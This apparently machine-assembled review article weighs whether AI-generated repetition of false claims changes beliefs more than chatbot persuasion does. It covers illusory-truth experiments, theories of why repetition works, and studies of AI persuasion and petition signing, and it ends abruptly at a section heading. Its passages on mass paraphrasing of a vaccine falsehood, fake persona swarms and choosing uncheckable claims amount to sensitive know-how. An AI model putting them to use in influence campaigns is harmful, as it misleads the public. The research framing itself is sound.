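# Does AI-generated repetition change beliefs more than persuasive argument does?

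## What volume and persuasiveness mean

A message can change what people think through repetition or through the strength of its facts, arguments and appeals. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect and have studied since the 1970s. Generative AI, software that writes text and makes images on request, makes both repetition and persuasive argument easier to produce. It can restate one false claim thousands of times, and it can hold a fact-filled conversation with anyone willing to talk to it. Any comparison of the two depends on which measures it uses, because "volume" and "persuasive" each cover several things that researchers measure separately.

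A post that circulated on Twitter in 2020 claimed that the Covid-19 vaccine was far more dangerous than the virus, and listed strokes, blindness and death among the vaccine's effects. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave posts like this one to ChatGPT, told it to keep the meaning while changing the words and their order, and got ten new versions of each. An operator could get ten thousand versions of a post by running the same request a thousand times.

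By contrast, a chatbot could argue the vaccine claim to one person in a single conversation, answering objections as they come up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), similar chatbots argued assigned positions on political issues with tens of thousands of British adults. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

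### Five meanings of volume

| Meaning of volume | Ten thousand wordings of the vaccine claim | One chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Content produced | 10,000 posts | One exchange of about seven turns |
| People reached | Anywhere from none to millions | One |
| Repetitions per person | None if each reader sees one post, dozens if the same readers see many | Few or none, unless the chatbot restates the claim |
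| Apparent speakers | One account, or thousands | One |
| Distinct claims in one conversation | Does not apply: every post makes the same claim | About six on average, more than 25 at the high end |

The amount of content produced is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative about belief, because people may never read the content. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe an extreme case, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects text for training language models.

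An exposure is one occasion on which one person sees or hears a message, and reach is the number of different people exposed at least once. Repetition occurs when the same person is exposed to the same claim more than once, in the same words or different ones. The total number of exposures doesn't distinguish reach from repetition. Ten thousand exposures could mean that ten thousand people saw a vaccine post once each, with no repetition, or that a hundred people saw it a hundred times each.

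A real campaign can reach many people while a small group receives most of the exposures. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examines accounts that a Russian organisation ran in the guise of ordinary Americans before the 2016 election. It estimates that at least 32 million US Twitter users could have seen posts from Russia-sponsored accounts over eight months. Yet among the 1,496 survey respondents whose feeds were studied, 1 per cent, or about fifteen people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign the median respondent had none. These figures count posts on any subject that appeared in a feed, whether or not the person read them, so even the fifteen most exposed people may rarely have seen the same claim many times.

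The number of apparent speakers is a separate matter. One account can post the vaccine claim a hundred times, or a hundred accounts can post it once each, and a reader may take the hundred accounts for independent witnesses. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to make this deception easy, since one operator could run thousands of personas, each with its own history and tone. That is a forecast about what current tools permit, and they did not measure such a swarm in operation. Rewording and multiplying speakers often go together in practice, but experimenters can vary them separately. Dash and colleagues kept the number of sources the same whether the posts were identical copies or AI paraphrases, so any difference between the two had to come from the wording.

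Claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation, is another kind of volume. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Making 25 different claims once each is nearly the opposite of making one claim 25 times, so evidence that claim density persuades people is not evidence that repetition does.

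### Persuasiveness and the four outcomes

Persuasiveness here means the average change in belief or attitude that one exposure to a message causes, compared with a control group that did not receive it. This definition applies whether the message works through sound argument, a trusted speaker, a frightening anecdote or something else.

The effect per exposure is hard to compare across formats because exposures differ in length. Reading a post takes a few seconds and the average conversation took nine minutes, so a conversation could easily have a larger effect per exposure but a smaller effect per minute of attention. Multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures also doesn't reliably give the total effect, because the tenth exposure to a claim may change beliefs less than the first, and may even backfire if the reader starts to feel pestered.

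The kind of change a message produces also matters. Someone who reads the vaccine post might come to believe that the vaccine is more dangerous than the virus. They might become more hostile to a vaccination programme, an attitude that can shift without any particular factual belief changing. They might conclude that many other people distrust the vaccine, which is a change in perceived consensus. Or they might refuse an injection. Dash and colleagues asked about belief, consensus and willingness to share separately. This was useful because, compared with unrelated posts, the AI-reworded posts raised perceived consensus for the campaign's broad narrative without reliably raising average belief in it. Willingness to share is a stated intention and only a rough guide to what people do.

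There is better evidence for the gap between attitude and behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate web page and entering a name and email address. The conversations produced 12.8 more signers per hundred people in the first experiment and 19.7 more in the second than conversations with an AI about a neutral topic. Conditions that increased support for the petition more did not reliably increase signing more. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions and 0.18 across eight.

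There were so few conditions to compare that the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Two other findings make the separation between changing attitudes and gaining signatures more convincing. Instructions to supply facts about the issue ranked among the best strategies for raising support but last of eight for signatures, though they still added 16.2 signers per hundred. Attitudes also moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An experiment that measures only attitudes can therefore miss the effect of a campaign that mainly gets sympathisers to act.

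### The two standard experiments

Most evidence on repetition comes from one basic design, which Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) divide into three phases in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. In the exposure phase, participants read a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. A retention phase follows, lasting from a few minutes to several weeks. In the judgment phase, participants rate the truth of a set of statements, half old and half new. The truth effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that experimenters usually pick statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, so that they don't answer from prior knowledge.

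*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) gives a typical example. Participants saw fifty trivia statements, such as one giving the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, for four seconds at a time. Some statements appeared once and others three, five, seven or nine times. A week later they rated the truth of those fifty statements and fifty new ones from 1 to 6. The researchers rotated the statements so that each set was old for some participants and new for others, which rules out the old ones simply being more plausible. Because participants read each statement while rating it, they were seeing a "new" statement for the first time and an "old" one for at least the second.

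Experiments on AI persuasion, by contrast, generally ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read an AI-written text or talk with a chatbot, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a political issue, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The effect was the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers each gave a stance on five propositions before and after reading one paragraph per proposition. One of the five paragraphs was a control on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

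The control group matters because people's ratings change the second time for reasons unrelated to the message, such as having just thought about the subject. Subtracting the control group's ratings removes these unrelated changes.

Repetition experiments vary how often people encounter a plain statement, and tend to measure belief in obscure trivia. Persuasion experiments vary the content of a message, usually deliver it once, and tend to measure attitudes on contested policy. Comparing results between the two therefore means comparing different subject matter, outcomes and audiences, and converting the results to a common unit cannot remove those differences.

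### Units of effect size

Ye and colleagues report repetition effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a score from the average), with a correction for small samples. In Hassan and Barber's experiment, old statements averaged 4.49 on the six-point scale and new ones 3.76, a difference of 0.73. The standard deviations were 0.60 and 0.67, or about 0.64 combined. Dividing the difference by this gives about 1.1. Small samples exaggerate this ratio, by up to about 4 per cent with fewer than 50 people according to *PERMUTOOLS*, a paper on statistical software. The experiment had 51 participants, so the correction barely changes the result.

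Hassan and Barber themselves report an effect size of 1.00 because their test compares each person with themselves and so uses a different measure of spread. Small choices like this change effect sizes, and results also vary considerably between experiments. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.37 across 182 studies.

Persuasion researchers more often report a percentage-point shift, the average movement on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement compared with a control group. Suppose two groups both start at 50. After a conversation, the first averages 61, while the control group has drifted to 51. The shift is 10 points. It could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The petition results are also in percentage points, but they measure the share of people who signed, not how strongly people agreed. An increase of 19.7 points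 means about twenty more signers in every hundred people.

A shift on the agreement scale can be converted into g by dividing it by the standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 10-point shift equals a g of about 0.4. That is close to the average truth effect, but the match means little because the first figure measures how far a conversation moved political opinions, while the second measures how much truer half-remembered trivia seemed than unfamiliar trivia.

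### Three separate questions

With these distinctions in place, the comparison between volume and persuasiveness becomes three questions, and the answers may differ.

The first question is whether ten encounters with the vaccine post would change one person's beliefs more than a single good conversation about it. Answering this properly takes experiments that vary both repetition and message quality, use the same claims, and measure the same outcome.

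A message's total effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it moves each of them. A post that moves a million readers by a tenth of a point has the same total effect as a set of conversations that moves ten thousand people by 10 points each. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach usually determines which message has the larger total effect, because reach varies far more between messages than persuasiveness does. His argument concerns how many people see a message and would hold even if nobody saw anything twice, so it doesn't directly support the idea that repetition is powerful.

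AI has clearly made it easier to produce text and invent speakers, but reach and repetition still depend on what platforms show and what people stop to read. Skilled chatbots face the same limit, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cautions that even exceptional persuasive ability does not bring unlimited reach. Only measurement can show how much of the extra output becomes extra exposures, and whether that increase outweighs any gain in effect per exposure.

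## Theories of why repeated claims seem true

Repeating a post about vaccines adds no evidence, but it still tends to raise belief in what the post claims. Psychologists disagree about why. Under some explanations, a large volume of AI text would weaken its own effect, while under others it would work even on readers who never saw the same sentence twice.

### Processing fluency

Most explanations of the illusory truth effect start from processing fluency, which is how easy a piece of information feels to take in. Reading the vaccine post once makes the second reading quicker and easier. The reader notices the ease but not its cause, and takes the ease as a sign that the claim is right. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* attributes this mistake to people being more sensitive to their feelings than to where those feelings came from.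 Ease from repetition alone feels the same as ease from a coherent argument.

Fluency, the ease with which a claim is processed, is a reasonable sign of truth. Hassan and Barber note that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat fluency as a marker of truth. People can also learn the opposite. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the truth effect reversed after participants came to associate fluency with falsehood.

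How easy a sentence feels also depends on the sentences around it. Dechêne and colleagues reported in 2009 that a truth effect appeared only when participants saw easy and difficult items mixed together. Ten thousand versions of the vaccine post should therefore gain credibility in a feed of otherwise new material. But if rival campaigns repeated every claim and rebuttal equally often, all would feel equally easy and none would have an advantage.

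If repeated claims seem true because they are easier to read, other ways of making a statement easier to read should also make it seem truer. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, point out that experiments on visual contrast, for example, have given mixed results, while repetition works reliably, so repetition probably does more than make reading easier.

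In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) looked for these other effects by timing people's answers. They used a diffusion model, which treats a choice between "true" and "false" as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends at one of two thresholds. Fitting the model to people's answers and response times gives estimates of how fast the evidence builds up, how close to the "true" threshold the process starts, and how long everything else takes, such as reading the words and pressing the key.

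In the first experiment, 75 people judged new and repeated statements ten minutes or a week after the exposure phase. For repeated statements, evidence for "true" built up faster, the decision process started closer to "true", and the other steps in responding took less time. All three effects were smaller after a week.

In the second experiment, 81 people saw a question first and then a one-word answer, which let the researchers measure reading time separately. People read repeated questions faster. Once the answer appeared, repetition no longer sped up the build-up of evidence, but the head start for "true" remained. The faster build-up returned when the researchers analysed reading and answering time together, which suggests that people begin judging a claim while still reading it.

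The fluency account predicts the faster reading. The other two changes have more than one possible explanation. A head start for "true" could come from a sensible expectation that familiar claims are usually right, and a faster build-up could come from better-connected memories of the subject.

### Whether knowledge overrides fluency

A reader who knows that the vaccine is safer than the virus might reject the post however easy it is to read. Psychologists have turned this possibility and its opposite into two small probability models. In both, K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that repetition leads them to answer "true", and G is the chance that they guess "true" when neither of these happens. The models differ in which step comes first. For a false claim, the chance of a "true" answer is:

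- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that most people can refute the claim, so that K is 0.9, and that G is 0.5. When people first see the claim, F is 0, and both models predict a 5 per cent chance of a "true" answer. If repetition raises F to 0.2, the knowledge-first model predicts 6 per cent and the fluency-first model predicts 24 per cent. For a claim nobody knows anything about, K is 0 and the two models make the same prediction, so experiments on obscure trivia can't show which is right.

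Fazio and colleagues concluded in 2015 that people judge a claim by its fluency, or how easy it is to process, before they draw on what they know. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, objected that the earlier test assumed people recognise false statements as easily as true ones. To reject the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, a reader has to recall what a glider is and notice the mismatch, which is harder than confirming the correct version. Shechter and Klauer reanalysed seven older data sets without that assumption and found that neither the fluency-first model nor the knowledge-first model performed better overall.

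They then asked 198 people to judge true statements, plausible falsehoods and glaring falsehoods. Repetition raised belief in all three, with standardised effects of 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for glaring ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these answers well and the fluency-first model did not. A second experiment, with 126 students, gave weaker support for the knowledge-first model. It still fitted better than the fluency-first model, but showing a helpful fact before each statement did not shrink the repetition effect.

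A month later, Schmidt and Heck cautiously favored the fluency-first model instead. In three experiments, they told participants what share of the statements was true. The fluency-first model fitted the answers in all three, and it was clearly the best fit in the third, which offered the largest rewards for accuracy. But they could not rule out a knowledge-first model in which people know less about false statements than about true ones.

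Their third experiment also casts doubt on whether F measures how easy a statement is to read, since that shouldn't depend on the share of statements people expect to be true. F was 0.08 among people told that 25 per cent of the statements were true, and 0.26 among those told 75 per cent. People seem to rely on repetition more when they expect to be told the truth, which is hard to explain if fluency affects belief automatically.

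Whether people consult their knowledge or rely on fluency first matters most for falsehoods that many readers could refute. If knowledge comes first, repeating such claims does little for a campaign, and teaching people the facts is a good defence. Schmidt and Heck suggest that if fluency comes first, warnings may help more than extra knowledge.

### Referential theory

*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) proposes that people judge a statement by how much stored information, or "references", its words call up from memory and how well these references fit together. For example, "vaccine" and "stroke" each call up references, even in a reader who has never connected the two. When the reader sees a post that connects them, the references become linked. Seeing the post again strengthens the link, so its claim seems more true.

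How well the connections fit together matters as well as how many there are. A post denying that the vaccine causes strokes uses the same words as the original claim but connects them in a conflicting way. Ye and colleagues describe an argument by Udry and Barber that repeated statements must keep the same meaning for the truth effect to occur. On this view, the denial should not make the original claim seem truer, though it might if familiar words were enough. The theory also suggests that glaring falsehoods gain so little from repetition because they clash with connections already in memory.

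If repetition makes a claim seem true by strengthening links in memory, a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact copy, because both strengthen the same links. An exact copy should work better only if the look of the sentence also matters. Laboratory experiments have directly compared exact copies with paraphrases.

Repetition may even lend credibility to claims that readers have never seen. In *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, Zhou and Ding (2025) report a truth effect for statements that follow from earlier ones, which they explain with referential theory. Someone who has read that A is larger than B and that B is larger than C would find it easier to believe that A is larger than C. By the same reasoning, an operator could strengthen the belief that the vaccine is dangerous by posting thousands of different stories about strokes, blindness and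 deaths, without repeating any of them. But this extrapolates far beyond chains of simple comparisons, and the reworded posts that Dash and colleagues tested did not reliably raise belief in a campaign's broad narrative.

### The rational account

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, question whether the effect is a flaw. Suppose a source mostly tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Any particular true statement is then more likely to be repeated than any particular error, so a reader who believes repeated claims more will be right more often. If the source never made errors, a single statement would be enough to establish a claim, and repetition would add no further evidence.

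In their model, a source makes m statements, drawn from z possible true statements and w possible false ones. The source has a credibility α, which can be read as how many times likelier it is to make any given true statement than any given false one. The reader has seen a claim n times and begins with some view of how plausible it is. If the source chooses each statement independently, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

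odds that the claim is true = starting odds × αⁿ × [(D − α) / (D − 1)]^(m − n), where D = zα + w

Each sighting multiplies the odds by α. The last term is a small correction for the times when the source made some other statement.

Take 100 possible true statements, 100 possible false ones and a source that makes 20 statements. If α is 3, then 75 per cent of what the source states is true. A reader who starts at even odds and sees the claim once multiplies those odds by 3 and by a correction of 0.91. The result is odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance that the claim is true. The same calculation for other sources gives these chances:

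| Share of the source's statements that are true | Claim not seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Seen three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 47% | 73% | 89% | 96% |
| 60% | 49% | 59% | 68% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 53% | 27% | 11% | 4% |

The top row reproduces two findings that Orchinik and colleagues wanted to explain: each repetition increases belief less than the one before, and people believe unseen claims slightly less. But the match may not be exact. *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings* uses a simple computational model to argue that existing accounts cannot produce the observed curve without extra assumptions, such as stronger memories of the first few repetitions.

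Repetition is weaker evidence for a claim when the source is less reliable. In this example, it provides no evidence when half of the source's statements are true, and it is evidence against the claim when fewer than half are. This threshold would be lower if there were more possible false statements. With 300 false statements and 100 true ones to choose from, a source that picked at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, and repetition would be evidence against a claim only if the source were right less often than that.

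Orchinik and colleagues tested the prediction by showing people 16 headlines, of which either 12 or 4 were true. In both groups, half of the repeated headlines were false, so participants could not have learned from those headlines alone that repeated claims tend to be true. Repetition effects were small in all of the poster's analyses, between 0.8 and 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. A later abstract of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, based on 4,947 participants, reports a substantially smaller effect among people who saw mostly false headlines. Most people in that group showed no truth effect, and some believed repeated claims less.

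From the worked example, one would expect a full reversal in that group. Sixteen headlines may be too few to undo a habit that serves people well elsewhere. Schmidt and Heck found that F dropped when people expected mostly false statements, which is consistent with the headline experiment. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also found a consistent result, that repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true, depending on the context in which people judge it.

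Other evidence suggests that people adapt less than the account implies. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* found the truth effect in contexts of both low and high advertising exposure, even though heavy advertising is a reason for distrust. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) raises another problem. The model treats credibility as fixed, but if repetition makes a source seem more credible, an unreliable source could gain trust just by repeating its claims.

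A flood of AI text also breaks the model's assumption that each statement is a separate choice. Ten thousand wordings of the vaccine post reflect one operator's decision to push one claim, so a reader who knew this should count them as a single sighting. The rational account therefore predicts that the flood will work as long as people mistake it for ordinary reporting, and that its effect will fade as they learn to distrust what they see. That distrust would also do harm, because readers who came to doubt a source's claims for being repeated would doubt the true ones too.

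### Forgetting the source

Judging a claim by its source requires remembering the source. Source monitoring theory, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues set out in 1993, holds that people generally work out a claim's origin later from whatever details they can recall, such as the look of a page or what they were doing at the time, rather than storing the claim with its source attached. These details tend to fade faster than the feeling of having encountered the claim before, which can lead to what psychologists call source amnesia. A month later, a reader may recognise the claim about strokes, forget that it came from an anonymous account and credit it to a newspaper.

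Source monitoring has to be combined with one of the other theories to explain why familiarity raises belief, but it does predict how the effect should change over time. At first, a reader who distrusts the account that posted a claim can discount the claim. Once the reader forgets the account, only the familiar claim remains. This is one proposed explanation for the sleeper effect, in which a message that people first discounted becomes more influential over time. Ye and colleagues make the related point that labeling a source as unreliable may help only if people remember the label when they judge the claim. A notice that a post is AI-generated could have the same weakness.

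Readers may also misremember one source as several, and believe a repeated claim because those sources seem to agree. Roggeveen and Johar compared this explanation of the truth effect with the explanation that repeated claims feel familiar, which earlier research strongly supported. But an operator with a thousand AI personas doesn't need readers to make this memory error, because the posts already appear to come from different people.

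### The elaboration likelihood model

The accounts so far mostly concern statements without arguments. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, deals with messages that contain arguments. "Elaboration" means thinking about the merits of a message. People elaborate more when they have a stake in the issue and enough time and knowledge to think it through, and whether they change their minds then depends on how strong the arguments are. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise, the familiarity of the claim or the number of arguments.

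Petty and Cacioppo showed in 1984 that the number of arguments can act as a cue. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a new compulsory exam. The number of arguments mattered more to students whom the exam would not affect, while quality mattered more to students who might have to take it.

A repeated post might therefore sway someone who is scrolling past, while a good argument might sway someone who has chosen to discuss the issue with a chatbot. The model also suggests two reasons why chatbots that make 25 factual claims in one conversation persuade people. People may weigh the claims and find them convincing, or the number alone may impress them. To test this, researchers would need to compare conversations that contain the same number of claims but differ in the quality of those claims. Repetition could also work with or without careful thought, since a second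 reading makes a claim more familiar but also gives the reader another chance to spot a weak argument.

Evidence from truth-effect experiments supports the model only in part. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect disappears when people focus on accuracy. But Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it persisted despite rewards for accurate answers, and they note that cognitive ability has little influence on it. Thinking carefully about a claim when first encountering it may protect people better than trying hard to judge it accurately later.

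Familiarity can also outweigh other cues. In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) showed 165 people difficult trivia statements formatted as Instagram posts. Half of the participants also saw "like" counts. Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by about seven, and showing likes did not reduce this effect. Low like counts lowered belief mainly in posts people had not seen before.

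### Predictions that separate the accounts

Most of the accounts predict that a statement will seem truer when it is repeated, so telling them apart takes more unusual tests. In *Truth by repetition… without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach told people that a statement had been repeated when it had not. This gives people a reason to infer that the statement is true without making it easier to read. The table lists this test with several others.

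| Test | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every claim equally often | The effect disappears: fluency | The effect remains: referential theory |
| Replace copies with paraphrases | The effect shrinks: fluency from the look of the words | The effect stays the same: referential theory |
| Repeat a denial of the claim | Belief in the claim rises: fluency | Belief does not rise: referential theory |
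| Tell people about repetition they did not experience | Belief rises: rational account | Belief does not change: fluency |
| Make the source mostly wrong | The effect vanishes or reverses: rational account | The effect remains: fluency as a reflex |
| Wait several weeks after people read a distrusted source | Belief rises: source monitoring | Belief stays low: people still remember the source |
| Give people a personal stake and time to think | Argument quality decides: elaboration likelihood model | Repetition matters as much as before: fluency as a reflex |

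## Laboratory experiments on repeated claims

In 1977 the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to rate the truth of plausible statements, some true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some false (the capybara is the largest marsupial), in three sessions held two weeks apart. In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were repeated and half were new. According to Hassan and Barber, ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, as much for false statements as for true ones, although nobody had given the participants any reason to change their minds.

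In this research, volume means how many times each person sees a claim, and that number is usually small. Most of the experiments test whether a claim, such as one in a post about vaccines, seems truer to people who have seen it once before. Only a few test the effect of a tenth or twentieth exposure.

### The average effect

Ye and colleagues found an average effect of g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), based on 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The studies date from 1977 to 2025, and almost all took place in Europe and North America.

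The average already includes a correction for publication bias, the tendency of weak or null results to stay unpublished. Small studies in the collection reported larger effects than big ones, and few small studies found no effect. An earlier review had found that 96 per cent of studies on the effect reported statistically significant results, a suspiciously high share. The correction fits a line relating each estimate to its imprecision, then uses that line to estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. The first draft of the meta-analysis had no such correction. A referee asked for one and warned that the uncorrected average was probably inflated, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The method is less accurate when studies differ widely, as these do, so 0.37 is approximate.

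Missing data was a smaller problem. The calculation requires the correlation between each person's ratings of old and new statements, which no paper had reported. Ye and colleagues calculated it from raw data where they could and filled in a typical value for the other 282 estimates. They did the same for 136 missing standard deviations. When they tried the most extreme plausible values instead, the average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. The same referee pointed out that filling in correlations could make the confidence interval too narrow.

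The bigger difficulty is that the results vary widely. Based on the variances that Ye and colleagues report, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects followed a bell curve, about one in five would be below zero. The average is therefore a poor guide to how repetition would affect a particular claim in a particular setting. The experimental features that the team recorded, such as the type of statement and the task, explain about 37 per cent of the variation between studies.

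### Headlines, first impressions and rewording

Several of those features bear on AI content. The table gives the average effect in each group of estimates.

| Condition | Average effect (g) | Number of estimates | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 309 | |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 | Smaller than for plain statements, but only just significant |
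| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 | No reliable difference, few estimates |
| Unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 213 | |
| Reading or listening only | 0.47 | 73 | No reliable difference from an unrelated task |
| Judging truth at first exposure | 0.10 | 78 | Clearly smaller |
| Same wording | 0.36 | 350 | |
| Reworded | 0.63 | 16 | No reliable difference, few estimates |
| Tested at once | 0.46 | 135 | |
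| Tested within a day | 0.33 | 138 | Comparisons between delays are inconsistent |
| Tested after two days to a week | 0.36 | 47 | |
| Tested after more than a week | 0.25 | 41 | |
| No sign of whether the claim is true | 0.43 | 287 | |
| A sign that the claim is false | −0.18 | 40 | Clearly smaller, and reversed on average |

News headlines resemble online misinformation more closely than trivia does, and repetition increased belief in headlines less than half as much. The evidence for that gap is modest. The confidence interval for headlines runs from 0.01 to 0.34, and if there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about four times in a hundred. Ye and colleagues suggest that readers may be warier of anything that looks like a social media post. They also note that experimenters usually choose trivia whose answers nobody knows, but don't always choose headlines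 that way. If the second explanation is right, a campaign could make repetition more effective by choosing claims that readers can't check.

The result for people who judged truth at first exposure is much firmer. It rests on 78 estimates and holds up after adjustment for the other features. Someone who asks whether the vaccine post is true gains some protection against the effect of seeing it again, but the protection seems to wear off after about two days. In one experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, people who had judged the statements at first sight showed no truth effect ten minutes later and a clear one after a week. This also explains how Hasher and colleagues could find the effect even though their participants judged every statement when they first saw it, since the participants then had two weeks to forget their answers.

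Rewording matters because AI can paraphrase claims so easily. The average effect is higher for reworded claims than for exact copies, but with only 16 estimates the gap could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that paraphrasing doesn't seem to make a campaign much less effective. The estimates come mostly from different studies with different materials, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that shows people copies and paraphrases of the same posts, as Dash and colleagues did.

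### Signs that a claim is false

When participants first saw a claim with some sign that it was false, they later rated it less true than claims they had never seen. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee asked the team to state this result plainly, because the nearly finished manuscript described only a reduction in the truth effect.

The finer breakdown by type is harder to use. Ye and colleagues give −1.12 for delayed corrections, −0.91 for immediate corrections, −0.73 for signs that the source was unreliable, −0.57 for hedges such as "it is unlikely that", and 0.04 for labels. Each figure rests on between 2 and 16 estimates. The same referee noticed that the counts for the separate types add up to 37 instead of 40, and the published paper still has this discrepancy.

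The figures don't fit the overall result either. Weighted by the number of estimates, they average about −0.68, far below the −0.18 for all false cues together. But they are very close to −0.66, the adjusted difference between claims with a false cue and claims with none. So they probably show how much each cue changed the truth effect, not how much of it was left. If so, the 0.04 for labels means that they changed the effect very little. If the figure is instead the effect that was left, labels almost eliminated it. Five estimates are too few to settle the matter, but people who cite this result in favour of labelling may be citing evidence against it.

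A better test of labels comes from the two advertising experiments in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, by Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025). In the first, 527 people read 60 statements about products from invented brands. Some statements had a bright red "Advertising" label, some had a blue "Study" label, and the rest had no label. Advertising made up 60 per cent of the statements for half of the participants and 20 per cent for the other half. After about a minute of arithmetic, everyone rated the 60 old statements and 60 new ones, all without labels.

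People rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, whether the statements had first been presented as advertising or as science. They rated the repeated advertising statements slightly lower than the other repeated ones, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The share of statements presented as advertising made no difference either. Because the test followed so soon, people had less time to forget than they would in ordinary life. A notice that a post is AI-generated gives readers even less information about its truth than an advertising label does, so it seems unlikely to be better at reducing the effect of repetition.

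In the second experiment, 519 other people saw the same material but judged the truth of each statement as they read it. The truth effect disappeared. This time the advertising label had a small lasting effect, and people rated the advertising statements slightly less true than the other old ones. Bell and colleagues suspect that people who judge a statement sometimes store their verdict with it and retrieve it later. A label may have an effect only if people judge the statement when they read it.

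### Opinions and images

Much political persuasion concerns opinions rather than checkable facts. For decades, researchers cited a 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues as proof that repetition works on opinions too, although the result was not statistically significant. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, revisited the question in three experiments with 552 people.

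In the first two experiments, participants sorted statements into facts and opinions by their wording, played Tetris for five minutes, and then rated old and new statements from 1 to 7. Repetition raised belief in factual statements but had no effect on general opinions, such as praise for an invention, or political ones, such as the view that the death penalty is among the best deterrents to violent crime. In the third experiment, different participants sorted the statements by topic instead, and repetition raised the ratings of facts, general opinions and political opinions by 0.12 points each.

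Riesthuis and Woods conclude that recognising an opinion as an opinion protects people from the truth effect. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The repeated statements were always the same ones, so a difference of 0.12 could partly reflect which statements the researchers chose. The choice of statements can't explain the change between the second and third experiments, which used the same statements, but for political opinions the difference rose only from 0.04 to 0.12.

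They also report that repeated general opinions seemed less true than new ones when participants had correctly sorted the repeated ones as opinions. But this analysis dropped the repeated statements that a participant had taken for facts and kept all the new ones. People may be more likely to call a statement an opinion when they already doubt it, which would produce the same pattern even if repetition had no effect. The three experiments do show fairly clearly that one repetition moves political opinions very little.

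Images differ from written claims because they don't state anything explicitly. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people genuine and AI-generated images, then later asked them to rate the credibility of a mix of old and new ones. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the study's plan before the researchers collect data, so it can't reject the study for a disappointing result. Participants found repeated images more credible than new ones, whether or not AI had made them, and this held across different kinds of image.

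Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, a news item about the study, adds that repetition had a larger effect on sceptical participants, meaning those who gave images low credibility ratings overall. It suggests that cautious people rely more on repetition. A simpler possibility is that their ratings had more room to rise because they started near the bottom of the scale. Either way, the study does not support the idea that general suspicion of images protects people from repeated fakes.

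### From one exposure to twenty-seven

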